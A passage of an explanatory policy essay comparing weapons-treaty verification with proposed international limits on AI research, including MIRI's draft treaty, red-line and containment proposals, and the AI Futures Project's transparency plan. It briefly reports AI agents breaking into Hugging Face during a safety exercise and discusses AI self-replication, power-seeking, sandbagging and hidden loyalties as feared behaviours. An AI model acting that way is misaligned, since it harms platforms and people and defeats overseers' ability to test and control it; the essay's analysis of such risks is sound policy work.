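The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention clearly prohibited producing anthrax for warheads,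 but it did not give other states the access to the sites that they needed. This is strong evidence against the idea that inspectors mainly lack an agreed rule.

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Daley notes in War on the Rocks that export controls also divided the negotiators. Under a general-purpose criterion, almost every piece of equipment can have a lawful use, so companies and defence laboratories would have had to show inspectors a great deal.

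Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) lists 190 members and describes procedural deadlock at their 2025 meetings. By the end of its ninth session on 21 August 2026, however, their working group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of its text and had five working days left, in December, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that if the members did not agree, "the whole process risks imploding".

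Even if the delegates agree on the text, nobody will start inspecting laboratories. The text would set up one mechanism to review new science and another for international cooperation, but on verification it only lists possible topics for future discussion. CBW Events also reports some talk among delegates of moving the effort to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of such weapons. Investigators can examine an attack without a prior agreement on what each laboratory is allowed to do.

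### The Chemical Weapons Convention: lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also uses a general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. But the negotiators added three schedules, which list chemicals that members must declare and allow inspectors to check. Sarin and mustard gas are in Schedule 1, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now commonly used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it.

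The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are lists of chemicals that mainly tell inspectors where to go. The treaty's general purpose criterion determines what is illegal, by banning toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes. A chemical's absence from the schedules therefore doesn't make it legal to use as a weapon. Chlorine is unlisted because cities use it to treat water, but dropping it on a town is still a breach. The Novichok nerve agents that poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018 were also unlisted. Members added them the following year, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

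SIPRI calls the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties. It has 193 members, and by 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, had overseen the destruction of every stockpile that a member had declared. But a member can keep weapons it has not declared, as Syria shows. Syria joined in 2013 and disclosed a weapons programme, and outsiders believed the programme was gone by 2016. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Other members then tried for years to bring it into compliance, without success, before a new Syrian government promised in 2025 to help dismantle what was left.

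Inspectors applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban found that Syria had broken it, but their finding did not stop the government. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing or lead to a demand in return.

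During visits to Ukraine in 2025, the OPCW confirmed that a riot control agent was present at battlefield sites, and several governments asked Russia for clarification. Police may use such agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare, so finding one in a trench is good evidence of its intended use. An unusual training method in an AI laboratory's code would give fewer clues about its purpose.

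### Nuclear safeguards: turning a promise into kilograms

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. They may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check what happens to the material. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned against relying on inspectors in this way.

The IAEA makes inspection manageable by defining a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. The IAEA aims to notice if this much goes missing, traditionally within about a month if the material could go into a bomb without much further processing. A state may own many times these amounts. Inspectors can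 start by comparing the operators' accounts with the material in the building.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%. These figures are invented. The uncertainty is

8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. Measurement alone could not rule out that someone had taken enough for several bombs, so inspectors also need cameras, seals and regular visits. The benefit of a numerical rule is that it shows how far the instruments fall short. A promise to use plutonium "responsibly" would have hidden the problem.

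The 8 kg figure is only partly technical. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. A lower figure would require more inspections, and a higher one would leave more room for theft or cheating. Governments accept 8 kg as a working standard even if they wouldn't all choose that figure.

Vaynman and Volpe point out that nuclear technology is fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why states let inspectors into such sensitive plants. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would reduce Moscow's temptation to attack.

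In Iran, by contrast, an agreed rule and working inspections led to a formal finding of a violation, but within days inspectors could see less than before. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in strikes on nuclear sites. SIPRI concludes that the attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring of Iranian facilities, although their stated aim was non-proliferation.

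### Three inspections or seven

The IAEA's members at least agreed on how much missing material would matter. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted in principle to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how much doubt to tolerate. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union proposed three visits a year, and the United States proposed seven.

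Some invented numbers show why the difference mattered. Suppose a country has 50 ambiguous tremors a year, of which five are secret tests. Inspectors choose which tremors to visit at random and always recognise a test when they get there. With three visits, the chance that they miss every test is

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) ≈ 0.72.

With three visits, inspectors would catch the cheating about 28% of the time. With seven, the chance rises to about 55%. A seismologist could calculate these percentages, and better instruments would raise them by ruling out some earthquakes, but neither would show whether a 28% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government, or whether the four extra visits are worth the spying they would allow.

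The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, as Daley notes in War on the Rocks, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the talks. Later that year they signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. In effect, they banned only the tests they could already monitor.

Even if states first agreed to forbid a class of AI research, they would still have to decide how often inspectors could visit, how many false alarms to tolerate, and what chance of missing a covert project to accept. The test-ban negotiators could not agree on such questions even though they had a very clear rule.

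### Can anyone tell the military version from the civilian one?

Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have limited some weapons and not others. They rate 24 military technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. They judge it by a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast a state could convert a civilian version into a weapon. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on how many tasks it performs and how cheap each additional unit is.

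The two scales match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Inspectors have to look more closely when versions of a technology look alike, and a close look reveals more when the technology is widely used. The study has 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States agreed limits in many of them, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. |
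| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed some narrow bans or accepted intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. |

The most persuasive evidence comes from two technologies that moved in opposite directions. In 1964, the United States wanted to freeze the number of long-range missiles and asked to inspect missile bases and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and facilities for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence analysts stressed how different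 space rockets and their launch sites had become from missiles and their silos. Better spy satellites, the usual explanation for the agreement, surely helped too.

Weapons in orbit became harder to identify over time. In the 1960s, American analysts thought they could recognise a bomb in orbit. Ten years later, spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The United States said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Those talks failed, as did two later attempts. The negotiators shared a general aim but could not agree which machines it covered, and an inspection close enough to settle the question would have exposed other military secrets.

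Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They expect that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, and that governments will refuse such inspections because so many other systems will use AI. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, though this means responding only after the damage is done.

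Their case is weaker for AI research than for AI weapons. Their scale measures whether outsiders can separate military from civilian uses. An agreement that limited every training run above a certain size would not require that distinction, though a rule that separated dangerous from safe research would raise a similar difficulty. Their sample also leaves out components and enabling technologies, including microprocessors, so it provides little evidence about whether states could count chips.

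The theory is also somewhat hard to refute. It predicts no agreement in one group of five cases, but that group includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which is counted as support because it has such serious verification problems. That is a reasonable view of the convention, but if both a failed negotiation and a signed treaty can support the prediction, the five cases are weaker evidence than they look.

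### What the record cannot show

Most treaties with working inspections cover things that inspectors could plausibly check. States often sign only what they already expect to be able to verify, as they did in 1963 when they left underground tests out of the test ban. The record therefore doesn't show that agreeing on a limit made the inspections work. If states had banned underground tests with only three inspections a year, the treaty might have had a clear limit and still led to constant accusations.

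Counting known violations would also be misleading, because a treaty without inspections can easily have fewer of them than a treaty with inspections. Investigators exposed Syria's use of chemical weapons partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that can investigate. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years while its accusers had no proof they could make public.

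The cases are also too few to separate the effect of a treaty's design from the effect of relations between its members. Russia stopped participating in both Open Skies and the Vienna Document as its relations with the West collapsed, and limits might not have saved either agreement. Limits did not protect monitoring in Iran.

These treaties also deal mostly with objects, such as tanks, warheads, nerve gas and plutonium. None of them divides ordinary scientific projects into permitted and forbidden ones. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest, but its ban does not cover research. Anyone drafting limits on AI research therefore has very little precedent to follow.

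## Draft agreements that say which AI research is permitted

Several groups have tried to write down what AI researchers may and may not do. The most detailed attempt is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff think that developers are not on track to build a superintelligence they can control. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's systems. The team expects negotiators to change the text and calls its own numbers guesses.

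### Why limits on chips are not enough

Under the draft, nobody may train a new model using more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, used three times as much. A laboratory that plans a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, show its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. States must also move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings that other states can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

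These rules would give inspectors something to measure, but they would soon go out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. The upper threshold is 100 times the lower one, so a run at the lower threshold would match what the upper threshold allows today after t years, where

3^t = 100, or t ≈ 4.2.

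If the treaty did not restrict research, in a little over four years someone with 16 H100s could do in a week what now takes them two years. A single discovery can also bring much of this gain at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. States could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers. The MIRI team thinks that would be wrong even if it were possible.

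So the draft restricts research too. Its drafters say this is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the chip limits working.

### Controlled and banned research

Article VIII restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed
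- ways of training a model across many small sites, or of evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last three are included largely because they would make forbidden training easier to hide. More efficient chips, for example, let a data centre do the same work with less electricity.

A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would divide restricted research into two classes. *Controlled* research could go ahead, but the home state would have to monitor it and let the technical body review it. States would have to prevent *banned* research (the treaty text calls it "prohibited") at home and could not fund, teach or publish it elsewhere.

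The MIRI team wants these restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general. But the restrictions cover a lot of people in AI and computer hardware. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the relevant hardware companies have around a million employees.

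How Article VIII applies to the training method that halves the computation a model needs depends on whether a halving is "dramatic". At the rate of progress the drafters assume, a halving equals about seven and a half months of ordinary improvement, while the transformer equaled about 22 months. An official could reasonably decide that a halving is not dramatic, but three such methods, each permitted individually, would together save more computation than the transformer did.

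The draft gives this decision to the technical body's Research Controls division, in which every member state would have a representative. The division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions, and revise which research is controlled and which is banned as conditions changed. The MIRI team compares the division to the American agency that decides from day to day which nuclear information is secret.

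The treaty text does not put any of the four kinds of research in either class. According to the drafters' commentary, Article VIII bans work on more efficient chips, but the article itself leaves that decision to the division. States that signed would agree on a purpose, four broad categories and a procedure, but would still have to decide most of what research is permitted afterwards. This weakens the claim that states must settle what is permitted before monitoring starts, since the most detailed draft available postpones much of that decision. Signing would still be a large commitment, because each state would agree in advance to stop whatever the division banned.

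### Fewer judgements about intentions

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an activity is a breach depends on its purpose. Two provisions of the MIRI draft would reduce inspectors' need to establish purpose. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, whatever they say their purpose is. The 1946 consultants wanted to treat uranium mines in the same way.

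The other provision is a list of approved techniques, and a laboratory may use only these in a run between the two thresholds. Inspectors who find an unlisted technique in the code don't have to work out whether it is dangerous, because it is not allowed in that run. Finding one would also suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research. A laboratory that wanted to use a new technique would have to ask the technical body to add it to the list.

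A list of this kind is easy to apply, but it delays good ideas along with bad ones. Article VIII would probably restrict model designs that are both more sample-efficient and more interpretable, because they improve capabilities, and it has no exemption for safety research. The technical body can authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but not for research into new designs. This is awkward for a treaty meant to give people time to learn how to build AI safely.

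### If the drafters are wrong

The most obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that it may misjudge where the danger lies. It assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need many specialised chips. The drafters admit that if researchers found a route to superintelligence that needed far fewer, the treaty would need updating and might become much harder to enforce. They also concentrate on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. Such judgements go out of date quickly. Once models can do this work, the drafters say, states would also have to monitor how people use AI, which would be more intrusive.

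For these reasons, the draft allows the rules to be changed. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the boundary of restricted research, the training thresholds or the permitted size of chip clusters. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Larger amendments also need the Council's consensus. The Council must call a review conference of all members every three years.

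The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. This protects both countries from rules they find intolerable, and the drafters see it as an advantage that the treaty is hard to weaken. But a veto can also block a stricter rule. If an American company discovered a much cheaper way to train models and the head of the technical body banned further work on it the same day, the United States could veto the ban, which would then lapse within a month.

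Other countries would have little control over rules that bind them. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could reject them, and any amendment it adopted would apply to everyone. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, give up or disable its large chip clusters. Countries that never joined would be denied such chips. If any of them appeared to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes. The agreement would thus entrench the two countries that lead it. The MIRI team replies that these two will have the largest say in any AI agreement, and that the Council can admit more members. It also accepts that governments could abuse the powers the treaty creates, but expects worse without a treaty, because the few people in charge of the first controllable superintelligence could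 become more powerful than any government. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that somebody will build one soon.

### Why the draft still starts with transparency

Another objection is that insisting on limits may delay any agreement. The MIRI team concedes that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign its proposed treaty, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it. In an appendix, the team therefore outlines steps by which states could start with less than the full treaty, but it calls the sequence hypothetical and does not recommend it.

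In the first stage, the two governments would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and AI research. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before very large training runs. Each would also tell the other once a year, in confidence, what its most consequential AI systems could do, what hardware they ran on, and where its data centres were. They would not negotiate limits on training and research, or test ways of checking them, until the third stage. The treaty would come into force in the fourth.

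Even the leading proposal for steering has a version that begins with transparency. But its yearly disclosures would leave out model weights and algorithms, so they might never include the new training method. The two governments would learn much more about each other's chips than about the research they would later have to classify as permitted or prohibited. The AI Futures Project's scheme would publish the research and keep only the weights secret, which would give a government more help in deciding where to set the research boundary.

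Starting slowly is also risky by MIRI's own account. Scher and colleagues argue that states should not wait, because chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Two stages of confidence-building could take years. But a draft kept in reserve would delay a transparency agreement only if negotiators refused to exchange information until everyone had accepted the draft's limits.

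### Looking for loopholes

Like MIRI, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a long halt. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, in part by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. In 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises short research contests, invited outsiders to *red-team* the plan, meaning to look for ways it would fail. Such contests can expose bad wording, but they provide little evidence about whether governments would sign.

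A ban on AI that improves AI would need careful wording. The MIRI team noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already claimed that AI was writing a substantial share of their code. If "improve" covers a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training software, the ban would stop ordinary work at every laboratory. If the ban covers only systems that work without people, a company could evade it by having an employee sign off on research that an AI system had planned and carried out.

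MIRI's draft has loopholes of this kind too. Article VIII allows the technical body to redefine restricted research "in accordance with" the procedure in Article III. But Article III lists the articles whose definitions the body may propose to change, and Article VIII is not among them, appearing only in the clause on emergencies. This is probably an oversight, but a government that disliked a new ban could argue that the body had no power to make it permanent.

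A more serious gap is that people can do a lot of research on a few chips. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored so that inspectors don't have to bother hobbyists. But Scher notes in a later catalogue that many important ideas take fewer than eight chips to develop, so a team could break the rule on research while staying well below the monitoring threshold. To detect this, states would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations.

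Researchers may also break the rule by accident. Article VIII classifies research by its results, and someone who tries a small change to a training program may find out only afterwards that it saves 90% of the computation. The draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. A researcher who made one would have to report it to the authorities and give up using it, even though it could be worth a lot of money.

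### Red lines, working conditions and favoured research

Other proposals avoid sorting research projects by limiting something else or imposing no limits. The table shows how each would treat the new training method.

| Design | What it controls | Who would settle a borderline case | What happens to the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | What AI systems do, and what people do with them | No body exists yet. Supporters suggest that scientists publish standards that others can verify. | The laboratory may develop it, but must not produce a model that crosses a line. |
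| Working conditions | How laboratories contain their models and report failures | A proposed international standards body | Work goes ahead, with the model cut off from the internet if it is good at cyberattacks. |
| Differential development | Which work gets money and computing power | Each funder, for its own budget | The laboratory may pursue it, but some funders would prefer other projects. |

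In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree on limits and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The statement did not specify the limits. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, divides its examples into uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. The signatories suggested that governments could draft the red lines, scientists could work out standards for checking them, and a binding treaty could follow.

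Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had been more specific. According to Transformer, they called for bans on AI systems that replicate on their own, seek power, carry out cyberattacks autonomously or *sandbag* (hide their abilities during tests). Senior Chinese scientists signed both statements. It is encouraging that experts from rival countries can agree on a list, although they are not responsible for enforcing it.

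A red line on AI behaviour does not go out of date when researchers invent a new algorithm, and it lets laboratories study whatever they like. Because it does not restrict research, an inspector who reads the code for a new training method has no violation to report. The MIRI team says it would also prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors enforcing a red line may therefore find a breach only after the dangerous model exists.

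VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. This would have clearly violated a ban on autonomous cyberattacks, but only once the attack had begun. The red-line statements do not yet specify whether a laboratory breaks such a ban when its model is able to attack, when it does attack, or when the laboratory fails to contain it.

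The break-in led other scientists to propose rules on containment. On 13 October 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published an open letter on models capable of cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. The signatories want laboratories to "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models", keeping them physically or logically separate from outside networks. A new international body would develop standards for safely connecting such models to the internet. Laboratories would have to report serious containment failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

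Under these rules, a laboratory could study almost anything in a sealed environment. The rules would also loosen as containment improved, whereas the MIRI team expects to tighten its thresholds if algorithms improve in spite of the ban. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as capable of cyberattacks, and a laboratory may not know this about its own model until training is well under way. But restricting a harmless model by mistake would do less harm than under a research ban, because the model might stay offline for a few months, whereas a ban could prevent anyone from ever building it.

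States could adopt a containment standard without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter partly supports that view, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes it as blaming some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". People who fear extinction and people who worry about sloppy security could support the same standard. However, it would do little to stop methods from leaking out of a laboratory as ideas, or to stop a state from using a perfectly contained model as a weapon.

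*Differential development* relies on encouragement. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for speeding up AI applications that would help people deal with the largest risks, such as tools for forecasting and for reaching agreements. Any government or foundation can start doing this alone, and can stop when it sets its next budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has also raised the possibility of moving resources away from the riskiest research once AI passes some threshold.

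Funders who favor less risky research still have to judge which research is risky, but they need only a rough ranking. They can agree that two or three lines of work are the riskiest without deciding about the hundreds of others. However, somebody else may pay for the work they stop funding. If a public funder stops supporting a method that halves training costs, AI companies have a strong reason to continue with it. A funding preference also isn't a rule that anyone can breach, so it gives inspectors no more to enforce than transparency does.

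### What governments have agreed

Governments have accepted much less than any of these drafts would require. The MIRI team cites a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but it covers military use of AI rather than research. The Trump administration has opposed broader rules. Transformer quotes its AI Action Plan, which criticises many international efforts for having promoted "burdensome regulations". The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and, as CNA notes, has no formal enforcement mechanism. In October, however, the administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, which is a step towards transparency between two allies.

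The main development between the United States and China came from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two countries' negotiators had already discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (Zhang, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American one says "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, wherever the Chinese one says "AI". The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but it would matter a lot in a treaty that banned superintelligence.

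The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Senior American and Chinese trade officials held a video call on 6 November, which appears to have dealt with economic matters, based on Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). A few days later Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the AI dialogue to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 17 November the talks were still due that month, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after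 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel is for warnings, and none of these announced terms restricts research or gives inspectors access to a laboratory. Specialists who spoke to VOA did not expect the dialogue to produce comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow.

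Even a warning channel needs a rule about which incidents it covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. A laboratory that discovered how to train a model with half the computation would not have to report it, because the discovery would not be an incident.

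## A plan to open the research first, and what auditors report

Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, a discovery like the cheaper training method would become public almost as soon as a laboratory made it. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an online discussion page, lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is what they think should happen instead. They give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

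The deal would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country, rather than a global regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the other members could check what those companies were doing.

### Who would see what

Companies would still own and run their data centres, which would be of two types. *Inference* data centres would run finished models for customers. They could accept any request but run only models on an approved list, and only verified outputs from those models could leave the building. Companies would train models and run experiments in *R&D* data centres. Several companies would share a campus, and American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure each company logged everything it did there.

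The logs would go into two internal databases. An opaque database would hold the model weights, the values a model computes as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's own researchers, could look at it directly. A transparent database would hold everything else, including the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Only people inside the site's security boundary could read it directly. Anyone outside could request a piece of it, or ask an AI system to search it and write a short report. A third, public database would hold whatever left the site, along with a record of what researchers had done on the computers.

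The AI Futures Project would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second and auction the capacity. Code and written results are small enough for this to be no great burden. A 10-megabyte code library would leave in ten seconds. Model weights are far larger. For an invented model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, they would take up the whole channel for

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

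The cap alone therefore wouldn't stop a patient thief, but the thief would have to outbid everyone else for eleven days and disguise the weights as something harmless, in files that anyone could download and examine. The AI Futures Project describes the cap as one layer of defence.

Members of the public could also rent computing power inside the R&D data centres and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as company researchers. An academic who suspected that the cheaper training method made models harder to control could test this without asking the company's permission.

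Customers' privacy would depend on how they used AI. Someone chatting with an older model could leave no record. Companies would have to log the work of AI systems that built robots or chips, or that did research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI systems that did AI research would have to run inside the R&D data centres. The scope rule already contains some judgements about danger, since someone has to decide which uses belong in each group and which models go on the approved list.

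### Four degrees of openness

The AI Futures Project compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Under *filtered transparency*, the researchers and their computers would be inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports on what the models can do and how they work, and the public would see only the text that both governments approved. Researchers could still go home. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors would have to stay on the site and could send no information out, so the two governments would have to rely on their auditors' judgement without hearing the reasons for it. The fourth option, which resembles the draft by Scher and colleagues, is to shut down all AI research that needs a lot of computation. Inspectors would need to count chips and visit buildings but would not need to read anyone's code.

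| Option | Who sees the research | What happens to the new training method | Guessed share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | The public gets it almost at once, and so do covert projects. | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site; others read redacted reports | Auditors can assess it, but researchers may carry it out in their heads. | 47% |
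| Algorithmic security | Only people who cannot leave the site | It probably stays inside, and outsiders cannot check the auditors' verdict. | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | Nobody may test it at scale. | No estimate |

These percentages are guesses, which the AI Futures Project calls very rough. Its staff are not security experts, and it would like such experts to make their own forecasts, including of how quickly the leaks would happen. Even total transparency does not reach 100%, because some progress is hard to copy. A rival can learn a new model design from a few pages, but it can't easily reproduce an enormous dataset.

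If the guesses are about right, opening the research to everyone would leak 20 percentage points more than filtering it, because even with filtering, researchers go home remembering what they worked on. That is a fairly small increase in exchange for letting the whole world check the work. But if each figure could be wrong by 15 points in either direction, the gap could be as large as 50 points or could disappear, so these numbers alone are not enough to justify total transparency.

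### Why the AI Futures Project would accept the leaks

The AI Futures Project wants to open the research mainly because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under Plan A, officials would repeatedly have to judge a company's *safety case*, its argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. If the evidence stayed secret, they could consult only the company's own experts or rival companies. Rivals would gladly expose a competitor's recklessness, but they share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and a government might choose the wrong advisers. If the evidence were public, anyone could find mistakes in a safety case, and a court could judge whether a regulator had treated a company unfairly.

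Publishing the training process would also make it difficult to build hidden loyalties into a model. Otherwise, a company or government might train a widely used AI system to favour its own interests, and its users would have no way of knowing. Preventing this is the AI Futures Project's second most important reason for preferring total transparency. A government auditor might miss a hidden bias, or notice it but have the same bias.

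The AI Futures Project also thinks that secrecy would achieve less than its supporters hope, since protecting algorithms from a determined state is extremely difficult. It expects openness to weaken the race between companies, because a company might not spend a year on a faster but less readable kind of model if its competitors would immediately share the benefit. One reader of the plan objected that even a few weeks' lead in selling a better product could be worth a lot of money.

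Openness may also discourage useful work. A company might decide not to test its models for deception if it had to publish any embarrassing results. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks of its own proposal. With filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would learn of the results, so the company would have less reason to avoid the test.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, calls total transparency a great goal "provided that covert projects can be suppressed". The reviewer had become less sure of this, because the plan depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute a covert project would need. A project that can copy two thirds of the world's new algorithms needs less compute than one that has to invent them all.

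### The limits built into the plan

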